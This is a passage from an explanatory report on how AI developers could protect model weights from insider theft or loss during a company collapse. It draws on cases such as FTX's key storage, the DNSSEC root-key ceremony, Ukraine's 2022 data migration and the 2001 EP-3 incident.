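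These claims are all still allegations. According to heise online's *AI secrets*, the suit against Li and an FBI investigation were both still open in June 2026. A written admission would be strong evidence if the court accepts it, but a company's summary of an admission is weaker evidence than the document itself.

xAI has done badly against Li's new employer. It sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She noted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had not plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI. In June she dismissed an amended version. Asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring, she wrote, and treating it as an attempt to obtain secrets could expose any employer to liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code,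 Ex-Staff*. xAI has appealed, arguing that she set an impossibly high bar, as MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported.

If Lin's reasoning survives the appeal, a developer whose staff leave together for a rival will have to pursue them mostly one by one. xAI can afford to pursue a single engineer, but a company that has just lost 200 people and most of its cash can't afford to pursue each of them. Whoever buys that company's assets may also acquire its right to sue. Disney bought some of Character.AI's legal claims after hiring most of its staff. It is unclear whether any of those claims concerned former employees, but a buyer that has hired the seller's staff has little reason to investigate its own new engineers.

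### When leavers take data

CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected hundreds of cases of insider crime in the United States. In 2011 its researchers studied the intellectual property thefts among them, which numbered only in the dozens, and found that many of the thieves had taken material within 30 days of leaving. They advised employers to monitor departing staff more closely during their last month.

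Ding's case fits that pattern only in part. The final download and the December uploads fell within the month before he resigned, but the main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned. An employer that checked only the last 30 days would have caught the December activity but missed the earlier year of copying. The last month is a good place to start, provided somebody then checks the older records.

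CERT's sample is also biased because it contains only thefts that somebody discovered. Employers look hardest at people who have just resigned, so thefts committed well before a resignation are probably under-represented. Most of the cases are too old to involve anything like a large AI model.

CERT's advice assumes that people leave one at a time. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees, almost the whole company, signed a letter threatening to resign, so all of them might have been starting their last month at once. OpenAI could not have monitored them all more closely than usual, because the people who would have done the monitoring had presumably signed too.

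### RAND's five levels

Developers mostly discuss protection for weights in terms from RAND's 2024 study, which defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
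| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the first level that explicitly covers insiders, but they matter at higher levels too, because a government can recruit or threaten an employee. At SL3, a developer would move its weights onto a few systems, reduce the number of people with access to them and run a programme to detect disloyal staff. The higher levels add stronger physical and technical barriers, including tight limits on outgoing data. At SL5, the machines that hold the weights are on an isolated network.

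RAND did not think any developer could reach SL5 soon, or without help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since begun drafting requirements for it, so that developers can design new data centres to meet them. Such a data centre would be much harder to steal weights from, but it would depend on more guards, reviewers and approvers than an ordinary one, any of whom could resign.

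The levels describe attackers and assume that the developer still has staff defending it. A developer that met SL3 could fall well short of it within days if its security team left, even if its systems had not changed. The assumption is reasonable for RAND's purpose, which was to study theft from functioning companies, but a buyer, a court or a regulator should not rely on a rating from before a collapse.

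### What developers promise about insiders

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found measures to protect weights in every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver. Developers generally promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind uses RAND's numbered security levels directly and recommends a higher level for each more worrying capability.

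METR found nine common elements in these policies, including weight security, accountability and the conditions for halting development. A plan for the company's own collapse is not among them. Eight of the policies set out when the developer would stop training a model, but stopping also requires people to give the order and guard the models already trained.

Anthropic has been unusually specific about insiders. In May 2025, when it raised the protection for its newest model, it announced that two people would have to approve access to weights and that it was limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. Version 2.2 of its policy, which METR examined, listed attackers this standard was not meant to stop, including insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders more generally. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, so the list shows what it claimed in 2025 and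 may not match its current target.

The standard's exclusion of sophisticated insiders reasonably reflected what Anthropic could achieve at the time, and was more useful than a vague promise to resist all theft. But it left out some of the people who matter most in a collapse. An administrator who has run the storage system for three years knows which alerts work and who reads them. If such administrators count as sophisticated insiders, the standard gave no assurance against theft by them even while the company was healthy.

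METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, calls for encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored staff access and measures against insider threats. It sets SL3 as the goal for a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own for no more than human experts would cost. The template exempts models weaker than one that anyone can already download, so it probably would have exempted Character.AI's. METR does not present the template as its own recommendation or as enough to make the risks acceptable, and it does not bind any developer.

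### How long a copy takes

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works well for weights because they are so large. The time needed to copy a model is its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, divided by the connection speed.

A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so someone could copy out the whole model in about 27 minutes. A security team might not be able to respond to an alarm in that time. At 1 megabyte a second, the same copy would take about 23 days.

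The replies sent to customers are much smaller than the weights. A 750-word reply is roughly 4.5 kilobytes, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows more than 200 replies a second. A popular service needs many more. Raising the limit to 10 megabytes a second would allow about 2,200, but would cut the time needed to copy the weights to a little over two days. The developer also has to apply the limit to the combined traffic on all routes out of the system, because capping one route doesn't limit the others.

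Egress limits do almost nothing to protect know-how. If the 2,000 pages that Ding took came to 20 megabytes, which is a guess, copying them out at a limit of 1 megabyte a second would take 20 seconds. A developer can protect material like the Google documents and xAI's source code only by controlling who reads it.

The amount of a model that can be copied out depends as much on the length of the crisis as on the speed of the line. At 1 megabyte a second, 432 gigabytes, or 22 per cent of the model, could have left during OpenAI's five-day crisis, and 78 per cent during the 18 days of the order against Anthropic. Part of a model is normally of little use without the rest. But Character.AI expected about 80 days between its bankruptcy filing and the closing of its sales, enough for three complete copies and part of a fourth. A strict limit might therefore protect the weights through a boardroom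 dispute even if nobody was monitoring transfers. In a bankruptcy, somebody would still have to monitor them, because the limit only allows more time to notice the copying.

### The same defences during a collapse

If only a few people have access to the weights, they probably work closely together and may feel the same way about the board. At OpenAI, about 95 per cent of the staff threatened to leave. If they had left, and people with access had been as likely to leave as everyone else, a group of 20 with access would have shrunk to about one.

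If two people must approve each action, at least two approvers have to stay. If a developer has ten approvers and each has a 95 per cent chance of leaving, there is a 91 per cent chance that fewer than two remain. With 30 approvers the chance is still 55 per cent, and the developer has given up much of the benefit of a small group. Splitting a key among several holders creates the same problem. In practice, friends tend to leave together rather than independently, so losing everybody at once is more likely than calculated here.

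The company can then leave the weights locked, which keeps them secret but may stop the service and prevent a repair, or let a senior manager override the rule, which returns control to one person at a particularly dangerous time. Two-person approval can also fail before anyone has left, because it depends on a dishonest employee having an honest colleague. Two people who have accepted jobs at the same rival may see nothing wrong in approving each other's requests.

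An approver outside the company would help with both problems. The cloud host could supply one, or an auditor could under a contract paid in advance, and neither would leave when the staff did. The developer would have to trust an outsider with a veto, but the outsider could not copy anything alone. For most developers, that is a better risk than a rule that nobody can follow after staff leave suddenly.

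An egress limit is the defence most likely to outlast the staff, because it works without anyone present. But someone can usually change the limit, and a collapse creates legitimate reasons to do so. The company may need to move its weights to a cheaper host, make an emergency backup or deliver them to a buyer, and a 23-day transfer would be too slow for any of these. Once an administrator raises the limit, it stops protecting the weights until someone lowers it again. A limit built into the hardware is harder to raise quickly. The developer can also leave the network limit in place and send a legitimate copy on an encrypted disk under guard, much as OpenAI delivered its weights to Los Alamos.

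A collapse weakens logging more than any other security measure. In December 2023 Ding told Google that the files he had uploaded were a record of his own work. Google had a full security team and only one employee to investigate, and it accepted a signed statement. In a collapse, hundreds of people would give the same explanation, and nearly all of them would be telling the truth. Departing staff save their performance reviews, engineers gather documents to write handover notes, and managers copy whole folders because they don't know what the company will need.

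The hypothetical developer, where 200 of the 500 staff have resigned, still has four monitors, who can work a combined 160 hours a week. If each leaver sets off one alert and each alert takes two hours to check, the monitors need 400 hours, or two and a half weeks of doing nothing else, during which nobody watches for new alerts. They could raise the threshold so that fewer downloads set off an alert, but they might then miss a thief's download too.

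The monitors can save most of that time by treating weights separately from everything else. A handover may require documents, code and passwords, but a departing engineer never needs a personal copy of the weights. The weights should move only between machines the company has listed in advance, such as the servers that answer customers. Any other movement should prompt an immediate phone call, whatever explanation comes with it. The monitors can check the documents later if the logs survive, so the company should keep a second copy of the logs where its own administrators cannot delete it, perhaps with the same outsider who approves access.

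Employers normally remove a person's access on the day they leave, or as soon as they resign if the job is sensitive. Google locked Ding's laptop three days after he gave notice, and only because it had heard about Zhisuan. The OpenAI staff who signed the letter had not given notice. Cutting off everyone who signed would have protected the weights from them, but it would also have shut down ChatGPT and might have led them to leave en masse, as they had threatened.

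A developer can instead remove only part of a person's access. If the company has separated the permissions beforehand, an engineer can restart servers, adjust filters and read alerts without permission to export the weights. The company could then withdraw everyone's right to export as soon as a crisis began, without accusing anyone. Character.AI needed such an arrangement for the staff whom Disney lent back.

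Access can also be set to expire automatically. If every permission lapses after a day unless someone renews it, departing staff lose access even when no administrator remains to revoke it. But if nobody can renew permissions, the remaining staff lose access too, and there could be no one left who can shut the model down properly. Permission to shut the model down should therefore last longer than permission to copy its weights.

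## Who holds the keys: FTX and the internet's root key

A developer can encrypt its stored weights so that the files are useless without a key. The key fits on one line of text, so it is far easier to copy or lose than terabytes of weights. If the developer collapses, control of the weights depends on who holds the key. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, kept its keys where many employees could reach them, and somebody took at least $372 million on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The organisation that manages the internet's root key divides control of it among people with different employers. It has kept the system working since 2010, including during a pandemic and when a safe would not open.

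### How FTX stored its keys

Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's private key can spend the coins in it, and no bank can reverse the payment. An exchange holds these keys for its customers. A careful exchange keeps a small amount of the coins in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, for daily withdrawals, and the rest in "cold" wallets, which are offline.

FTX advertised itself as a safe place to store coins but kept most of them in hot wallets, according to Fortune's (2023) summary of the first interim report by the company's new managers. The managers found that FTX stored the keys to billions of dollars' worth of coins in a cloud service designed for passwords, TechTarget reported, and any of the many employees with access to it could transfer the coins alone. They also found a plain-text key to a wallet holding more than $100 million, according to The Block. FTX seldom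 required several keys for a transfer. When it did require three, it stored them all in one place, according to CoinGeek. It also kept many keys without proper backups, so it could have lost coins permanently even without a theft.

John Ray, who had handled the collapse of the energy company Enron, took over as FTX's chief executive on 11 November. Six days later, he told the court under oath in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) that two founders, Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, had controlled access to the main businesses' digital assets. This and the later finding that many employees could move coins are probably both true, because the founders decided who was supposed to have access but did little to keep everyone else out. FTX used an unsecured group email account as the master login for its private keys around the world.

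The new managers were investigating possible legal claims against the founders, so they had some reason to describe the previous management harshly. But they said specifically where the keys were, and others could check this against the company's servers.

FTX also had no reliable inventory of its accounts, staff or wallets. Ray could not get an accurate list of bank accounts or a complete list of employees, and his team could not find some presumed employees. FTX had not checked its records each day against the blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted conversations automatically. Ray needed the founders' help to find the remaining wallets, and he complained that the founders had failed to identify some of them.

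Some of FTX's regulated subsidiaries were in better condition. The two founders' control of digital assets did not extend to LedgerX, which a US financial regulator supervised and which appeared to be solvent. LedgerX held about $303 million of the $564 million in cash that Ray had located across the group. Cash in a bank is easier to protect than coins in a hot wallet, but the contrast suggests that outside rules on custody can work even when the parent company has few of its own.

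### The day of the bankruptcy

On 10 November 2022 the Bahamas securities regulator froze the assets of FTX's local subsidiary. Early the next day, the directors of two Australian subsidiaries handed the companies to administrators. Bankman-Fried was meanwhile discussing his resignation with lawyers and his father, a law professor. At about 4.30 a.m. New York time on 11 November he agreed to resign, and Ray received all the chief executive's powers. Ray's first official act was to authorise the bankruptcy filing.

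The unauthorised transfers began that same day. Ray's team immediately started moving the coins it could still reach into cold storage, and by 17 November it had secured about $740 million in new wallets. Of the coins either secured or taken, roughly a third by value had gone to whoever made the transfers. Somebody also created about $300 million of FTX's own tokens without permission after the filing. Ray had hired investigators to find out who was responsible but had not yet named anyone.

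Six days after Bankman-Fried handed over authority to Ray in a single agreement, Ray still could not safely open the stores that held FTX's sensitive data. People were also trying to break into them, and Ray's advisers warned that opening them might expose their contents to the intruders. He planned to ask the court for permission to take special measures. Until then he could not even list the 50 largest creditors, because the customer records were inside.

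The emergency move protected the $740 million because each new wallet had a new key, so someone who knew the old one could no longer use it to take the money. Moving model weights to a secure site would only prevent further copying, because any copy already taken would still work.

FTX also owned shares in Anthropic. Nobody could have taken those by copying a password, because a company keeps its own record of its shareholders. Weights are more like crypto coins, in that a copied password could be enough to take them.

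### What the root key does

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let a computer check that an answer is genuine. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below it. The root zone, the directory of endings such as .com and .uk, is at the top, so all the signatures depend on one key, the root zone key signing key. If someone stole it and could also intercept internet traffic, they could send people to false addresses that their computers would accept as genuine.

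ICANN, a non-profit based in California, is responsible for this key, and an affiliate looks after it as part of a function known as IANA. A separate company, Verisign, signs the root zone from day to day with its own key. The root key is regularly used only to sign Verisign's keys, at ceremonies held about once every three months. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* listed the 63rd ceremony for 12 November 2026, to approve the keys for the first quarter of 2027.

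The current rules are in IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (April 2025) and *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (October 2025). They require IANA to keep the private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally. The key may leave the device only in encrypted form, for backup or for transfer to the other site. An employee can therefore use the module during a ceremony without seeing the key.

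### The ceremony

IANA needs at least seven people in four roles to use the key:

| What they open | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| The safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| The safes holding the modules and the access cards | Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs |
| The module itself | Three of seven crypto officers |

The crypto officers come from the wider internet community and cannot be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Each has a physical key to a deposit box inside one of the safes. The box holds a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag. At the ceremony, the officers open their boxes and put three cards into the module, one after another. The participants check that the request to be signed is the one Verisign sent, and then the module signs it. Enough officers must stay in the room while the module is active. IANA's *Trusted Community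 Representative Roles* adds that the officers act as witnesses and report back to the public on how the ceremony went.

IANA records access to these areas on video, reviews the logs after every ceremony, and publishes the scripts, logs and photographs. The policy also includes the PIN for the smartcards, 11223344. Publishing it adds very little risk because a thief can't use the PIN without access to the cards.

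IANA calculates that if 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a dishonest group able to use the key is less than one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent. The overall chance is much lower only because the group also needs dishonest staff in the other roles. The calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's, which is reasonable for strangers but less so for colleagues whom the same person could bribe or persuade.

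IANA runs at least two complete sites, which have long been in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. It uses them about equally often, and this regularly confirms that each one works. IANA may not put a new root key into use until every site has its copies. After a disaster at one site, IANA aims to restore essential operations within 48 hours and to recover fully at another site within a week.

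Another seven outsiders each hold a share of the secret that encrypts the backups, and any five of them together can reconstruct it. They keep their shares in different parts of the world, and each must prove once a year that they still have theirs. Without this check, IANA might discover only in an emergency that three holders had lost their shares, leaving too few to decrypt the backups.

### The jammed safe and the 2020 travel restrictions

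IANA had planned a ceremony in El Segundo for 12 February 2020. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance could not open one of the safes because its lock had failed. A locksmith drilled it open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February. Internet users noticed nothing, because Verisign already had signatures to last well beyond that date. IANA plans for Verisign to have at least 33 days' worth left even if people arrive at a ceremony and find the key gone.

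By the next ceremony, on 23 April, the pandemic had stopped most international travel. The officers sent their deposit-box keys ahead and took part by video, while a few staff opened the boxes. They signed nine months' worth of Verisign's keys instead of three, so that IANA would not need another ceremony until 2021. ICANN confirms that the remote attendance was a temporary response to the pandemic.

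IANA added a plan for long absences on 7 April 2020, 16 days before that ceremony, according to the change log in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025). IANA normally limits how far ahead it can sign, because a signature made in advance stays valid even if circumstances change. Under the plan, it may make extra signatures but must store them securely and release them only as Verisign needs them. Executives at both organizations must agree. IANA had time to write this plan because its existing signatures had not run out, but an AI developer whose monitoring team has resigned may not have even a day to write one.

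Under the same procedure, if the officers can neither attend nor send their keys, and the signatures are about to expire, staff may film themselves drilling into the deposit boxes. All the cards are in the building and the PIN is public, so staff could then sign without any of the officers. The officers make it difficult to misuse the key secretly, but they cannot physically stop ICANN from using it openly.

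This is a sensible compromise for ICANN, which has continuing management and observers who would object to a suspicious drilling. It would be riskier for a developer whose board and staff were in dispute, because whichever side controlled the building could declare an emergency, drill into the boxes and take the weights. The developer would be safer if at least some shares of its key were held elsewhere by people who answered to neither side.

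### Replacing a key

IANA can also replace the root key. On 11 October 2026 it switched to a key generated in 2024, the second such change since signing began in 2010. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, wrote in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch had gone as planned, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. According to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, after which up-to-date computers should stop trusting it.

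If somebody stole the root key, IANA could publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours, though every computer that checks signatures would have to trust the new key. IANA could also make a new key if it lost the old one. A developer cannot recover from theft or loss as easily. It cannot revoke stolen weights, and if it encrypts every copy of a model and then loses the key, it can replace the model only by training again, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. It therefore has more reason than IANA to fear both a quorum that is too easy to assemble and one that nobody can assemble.

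### Splitting a secret

The simplest way to divide a secret is to give each person a piece of it, but then if one person is missing, the others can't recover all of it, and every piece reveals part of the secret. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while a single point could be on any number of lines.

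Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme chooses a random slope, in this case 5, and writes down the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 12
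- f(2) = 17, which leaves a remainder of 0
- f(3) = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5

The first and third holders can now recover the secret without the second. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17. Two steps along the line add 10, so each step adds 5. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret from 12. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 12, or 1 with a slope of 11, and so on through all 17 possibilities, each equally likely. For a quorum of three, the scheme uses a curve with an x² term, because determining such a curve takes three points. A quorum of k needs powers of x up to k − 1. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number so large that nobody could try all the possibilities.

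A developer would encrypt the weights once and divide the short encryption key among the holders, rather than divide the weights themselves. The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the machine they use then has the complete key. IANA requires its holders to do this inside a hardware security module. If a developer used an engineer's laptop instead, that engineer could keep the key, and decrypting the weights would no longer require a quorum.

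### When too few holders remain

A quorum has to be large enough to prevent a small group from misusing the key but small enough to assemble in an emergency. With seven holders, each absent independently of the others, the chance of having enough people is:

| Chance that each holder is absent | At least three of seven available | At least five of seven available |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 85 per cent |
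| 50 per cent | 77 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 0.0006 per cent |

The first row roughly describes an ordinary bad week, when some people are ill, travelling or not answering the phone. Even then, a five-person quorum would be unavailable about one time in seven. This is probably why IANA requires only three officers at its ceremonies and keeps the five-person rule for reconstructing a backup, which it should rarely need to do.

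The last row shows what a developer might face if all seven holders were employees who felt as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, when about 95 per cent of them threatened to resign. Reducing the quorum from five to three would hardly help. Reducing it to one would raise the chance of reaching a quorum to about 30 per cent, but any single holder could then take the weights.

Choosing different holders works much better than changing the number. Suppose only three of the seven work for the developer, and the other four are outsiders with no stake in the dispute. If each employee has a 95 per cent chance of being absent and each outsider a 20 per cent chance, a three-person quorum is available 84 per cent of the time. With five outsiders and two employees, that rises to 95 per cent.

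The developer would then have to accept that three outsiders could unlock its weights without any of its employees. IANA limits this danger by having its own staff control the room and the safes, but a collapsing developer might have no staff left. The developer could instead keep an encrypted backup with an independent custodian, whose guards would control the building while the outsiders held the key, so neither could read the weights without the other.

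Key holders who work for different companies may still take the same side if they are former colleagues, own shares in the developer or hope to join the same rival. A holder from Microsoft would have been a poor choice for OpenAI in 2023, because Microsoft was offering to hire everyone who left. Auditors, retired judges or university researchers would be less likely to take sides, but they would need to understand what they were being asked to approve.

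Key holders can all be unavailable at the same time even if they have little in common. IANA's officers had different employers, but the pandemic kept them all at home in the same month. They were willing to help, so they could still send their keys. OpenAI's staff could all have come to work but might have refused. A developer needs spare time and couriers in case key holders cannot travel, and it needs some holders whose loyalties differ from the staff's in case the staff walk out.

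### Stored weights and running models

Splitting a key protects weights in storage, so it suits backups, retired models and unreleased models that nobody is using. But to answer a customer, a computer has to load the weights into memory and decrypt them. Someone with enough control over the machine can then copy them without asking any of the key holders.

A hardware security module cannot solve this by running the model itself. The module does one small calculation with the root key, which is 2,048 bits (256 bytes) long. A 2-terabyte model is nearly eight billion times as large and needs many powerful chips to run. Some newer processors can shield part of their memory from the machine's administrators. This makes copying the weights harder, but they are still decrypted inside that memory, and someone has to decide which software may read them. For a running model, the developer depends more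 on access controls and limits on outgoing data than on a quorum.

The two kinds of protection also affect each other. If the key holders disappear while a model is running, the servers will probably keep serving customers, since they have already decrypted the weights. A server that restarts needs the key again. If it gets the key automatically, the service can resume, but anyone who controls the server may be able to get the key too. If every restart needs three people, one power cut could take the whole service offline until they can be found.

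IANA avoids this problem with its two levels of keys. The quorum meets every few months to approve the key that Verisign uses each day, and each approval is valid for no more than 21 days. A developer could do the same by having its outside holders approve an everyday decryption key for the servers. The key would expire after a few weeks unless the holders renewed it. The service could then survive a boardroom dispute without a meeting of the holders, while servers in an abandoned data centre would eventually become unable to reload the model. The expiry would not affect weights already in memory, or a copy made while the key still worked.

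## Moving or destroying data in an emergency: Ukraine in 2022 and a US Navy aircraft in 2001

A custodian who has to abandon a building can take the data out, destroy what is there, or do both. In 2022 Ukrainian officials moved government data abroad because they feared that Russia would destroy the servers. In 2001 the crew of a US Navy surveillance aircraft tried to destroy secret material because they were about to land in China. A developer leaving a data centre would face both risks, since it could lose its only copy of a model or leave a usable copy behind.

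### The law that kept Ukraine's data at home

*Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reports that Ukrainian law used to require most government data and some private data to stay on servers inside the country. In December 2021 the president signed another law, on public registers, that barred processing personal data abroad. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that parliament already wanted to undo this ban through a bill on cloud services.

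Parliament passed that bill on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, with 232 votes. Legislators had been considering it since December 2019. The European Business Association, which had objected to a ban on storing data abroad, said the final text resolved the problem.

The new law may not have been in force when officials began moving data. Baker McKenzie had warned that the draft would take effect only six months after publication, and the digital ministry announced the signed law on 16 March (Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law on cloud services*). Two days later parliament announced a second law, which let public bodies run their systems and registers on cloud servers abroad (Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022)). BRDO, the policy group that drafted the second law, said it also covered backup copies. Officials who copied data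 in late February were therefore probably relying more on parliament's obvious intentions, or on wartime powers, than on a statute already in force.

A private developer could not count on the same tolerance. If US export controls cover a model's weights, sending them to a foreign data centre requires a licence. The developer should apply for one before an emergency or choose a second site in its own country.

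### Storage devices from Dublin

The best-known anecdote about the move comes from Amazon, which had a commercial interest in telling it. Liam Maxwell, who works with governments for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, met Ukrainian officials over lunch at their London embassy on the day of the invasion. They listed the most important applications on paper. AWS sent three Snowballs, rugged storage devices about the size of a suitcase, from Dublin to Poland, and Ukrainian officials helped take them overland to Kyiv. Maxwell told The Stack (*AWS saves Ukraine data*) that the devices were in the country within 48 hours of the lunch. Officials then copied data from government servers onto them.

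By the end of 2022 AWS reported holding more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of Ukrainian data. Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* lists 27 ministries, 18 universities, a large online school and dozens of private companies as sources of the data, though headlines often attributed all of it to the government. One Snowball can hold up to 80 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon saved over 10PB of vital Ukrainian data using Snowball Edge SSDs*, so the first three could have carried at most 2.4 per cent of the total. The rest must have followed in later shipments or over the internet.

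PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved 4 petabytes of data and 270 applications from 3,500 servers after getting permission from the central bank. AWS's *PrivatBank Case Study* gives the time as two months, while another AWS page gives less than 43 days. The two figures may have different starting points, and both come from advertisements, but even two months is short for a bank with 1,200 branches.

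Model weights would take far less time to move. At PrivatBank's average rate, a 2-terabyte model would take 30 to 45 minutes, and a single Snowball could hold 40 copies. An egress limit would make sending the model over the network far too slow, so the developer should keep suitable disks on site and know who may carry them out. Restoring the service would take longer than moving the weights. PrivatBank had to rebuild its applications on ordinary rented servers, which AWS had plenty of, but a developer would need thousands of scarce AI chips at the new site, as well as the filters and monitoring tools that make the model safe to offer.

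### Relying on foreign cloud companies

Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the move had saved his country's government and economy. In Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022), he said that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud". Missiles can destroy cloud data centres, but Ukraine's data were now in countries that Russia was much less likely to bomb.

In return, Ukraine had to trust foreign companies to keep serving it. Three American providers (AWS, Microsoft and Google) have more than two-thirds of the world market, according to Chambers' *The National Bank of Ukraine to regulate the use of cloud technologies*. Chambers' *Peculiarities of cloud service operations in Ukraine* explains that Ukraine suspended the registration of cloud providers during the war because it had not approved some of the necessary requirements and forms. The government adopted detailed rules only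 in 2025. An official quoted by Odessa Journal said that Ukraine could put its systems in the clouds of NATO countries but would keep the register of conscripts on its own territory.

Ukraine made a reasonable choice when it moved data to Amazon's cloud in 2022, because losing the data was a more immediate danger than a dispute with Amazon. A developer's cloud host, however, may also be an investor, a rival or subject to orders from another government. If the developer encrypts its backup and keeps the key, the host cannot use the files, though it could still refuse to return them.

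As a precaution, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up what it calls a data embassy, a server room in a Luxembourg data centre that holds copies of Estonia's most important registers. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the room without Estonia's permission. The two countries needed a special agreement to protect the room because it is not an embassy in the ordinary legal sense.

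If Estonia came under attack, it would already have the legal authority, the machines and a recent copy of its data in Luxembourg. Ukraine had to arrange all of these within weeks. A company cannot sign a treaty, so its backup abroad would normally be subject to local courts and searches. A developer could still adopt the practical parts of the arrangement by keeping its own locked equipment at a distant site, updating the backup on a schedule and regularly testing that it can run the model there.

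### Fifty-five minutes to protect an aircraft's secrets

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with an EP-3E, a US Navy aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The EP-3E's pilot pulled out of a steep dive and landed at a Chinese military airfield on Hainan. Investigators from the armed forces and the National Security Agency later interviewed all 24 crew members and examined the recovered aircraft. Their secret report became public with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

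The crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing, and about 26 more before they left the aircraft, according to the timeline in the EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* (2001). They spent the first few minutes preparing to jump out by parachute. The investigators concluded that the crew still had enough time to throw all the sensitive material overboard, but a lot of it reached Hainan:

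| Material | What the crew did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95 per cent and tore up the rest by hand | China kept some of the pieces, which experts could probably reassemble |
| 16 encryption devices | Erased the keys inside them | China got the devices but could not recover the erased keys |
| Three laptops for analysing radar | Threw out two and left one | China could read the third |
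| Three computers for analysing communications | Hit one with an axe, threw one on the floor and put one away undamaged | China got all three, at least two with their data intact |
| Built-in radar receivers | Erased the memory and smashed the displays | The most important components survived |

### Why so much survived

The Cryptologic Assessment Team identified poor training as the main cause. Only one person had practised emergency destruction in flight. Eight had no training in it, although the squadron's rules required a drill on every deployment. Nobody opened the written plan that was on board.

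The crew also had no shredder, and their axe was a dull hatchet meant for cutting a way out of the aircraft. Someone used the metal box of secret keys as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time picking up its contents. They attacked screens and controls because these were easy to reach, and left sturdier parts that held more information.

Under the squadron's plan, the crew had to destroy everything if the aircraft was going to land in hostile territory or crash in shallow water. In water deeper than 6,000 feet, they were supposed to let the material sink with the aircraft. The pilot first announced that he would ditch in the sea and then decided to land, but most of the crew did not hear this because of noise and disconnected headsets. The officer responsible for the communications equipment still expected to ditch, so he had it packed away instead of thrown out. Several people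 thought this was a mistake but did not say so.

Nobody on the ground had a reliable list of what was missing. The inventory named documents and computers but not the files on the hard drives, and some drives held material the crew did not know about. Investigators learned about some of the secret material only after China returned the aircraft. The aircraft was also carrying nearly a month's worth of cryptographic keys it did not need for the flight.

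The same weakness had appeared after North Korea captured a US intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, in January 1968. Almost a year later, interviews with the crew revealed that old keys from November and December 1967 had still been aboard. Officials had not reviewed the messages sent with those keys because they had made a wrong assumption in January about what the ship was carrying (U.S. Department of Defense's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*).

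The EP-3 crew also destroyed some things too soon. They passed the pilots' emergency checklists back to be destroyed while the pilots were still trying to control the aircraft. They cut the power to a satellite radio, which erased its stored frequencies. After the landing, one officer remembered the right frequency, so the crew could report where they were.

According to CBS News, a separate Navy inquiry found no fault with the crew and noted that they were probably still in shock. The Cryptologic Assessment Team called the crew's handling of secret material poor but mostly blamed the organisations that had sent them out untrained. The two judgements are compatible, because people who have just survived a mid-air collision are unlikely to improvise a good procedure.

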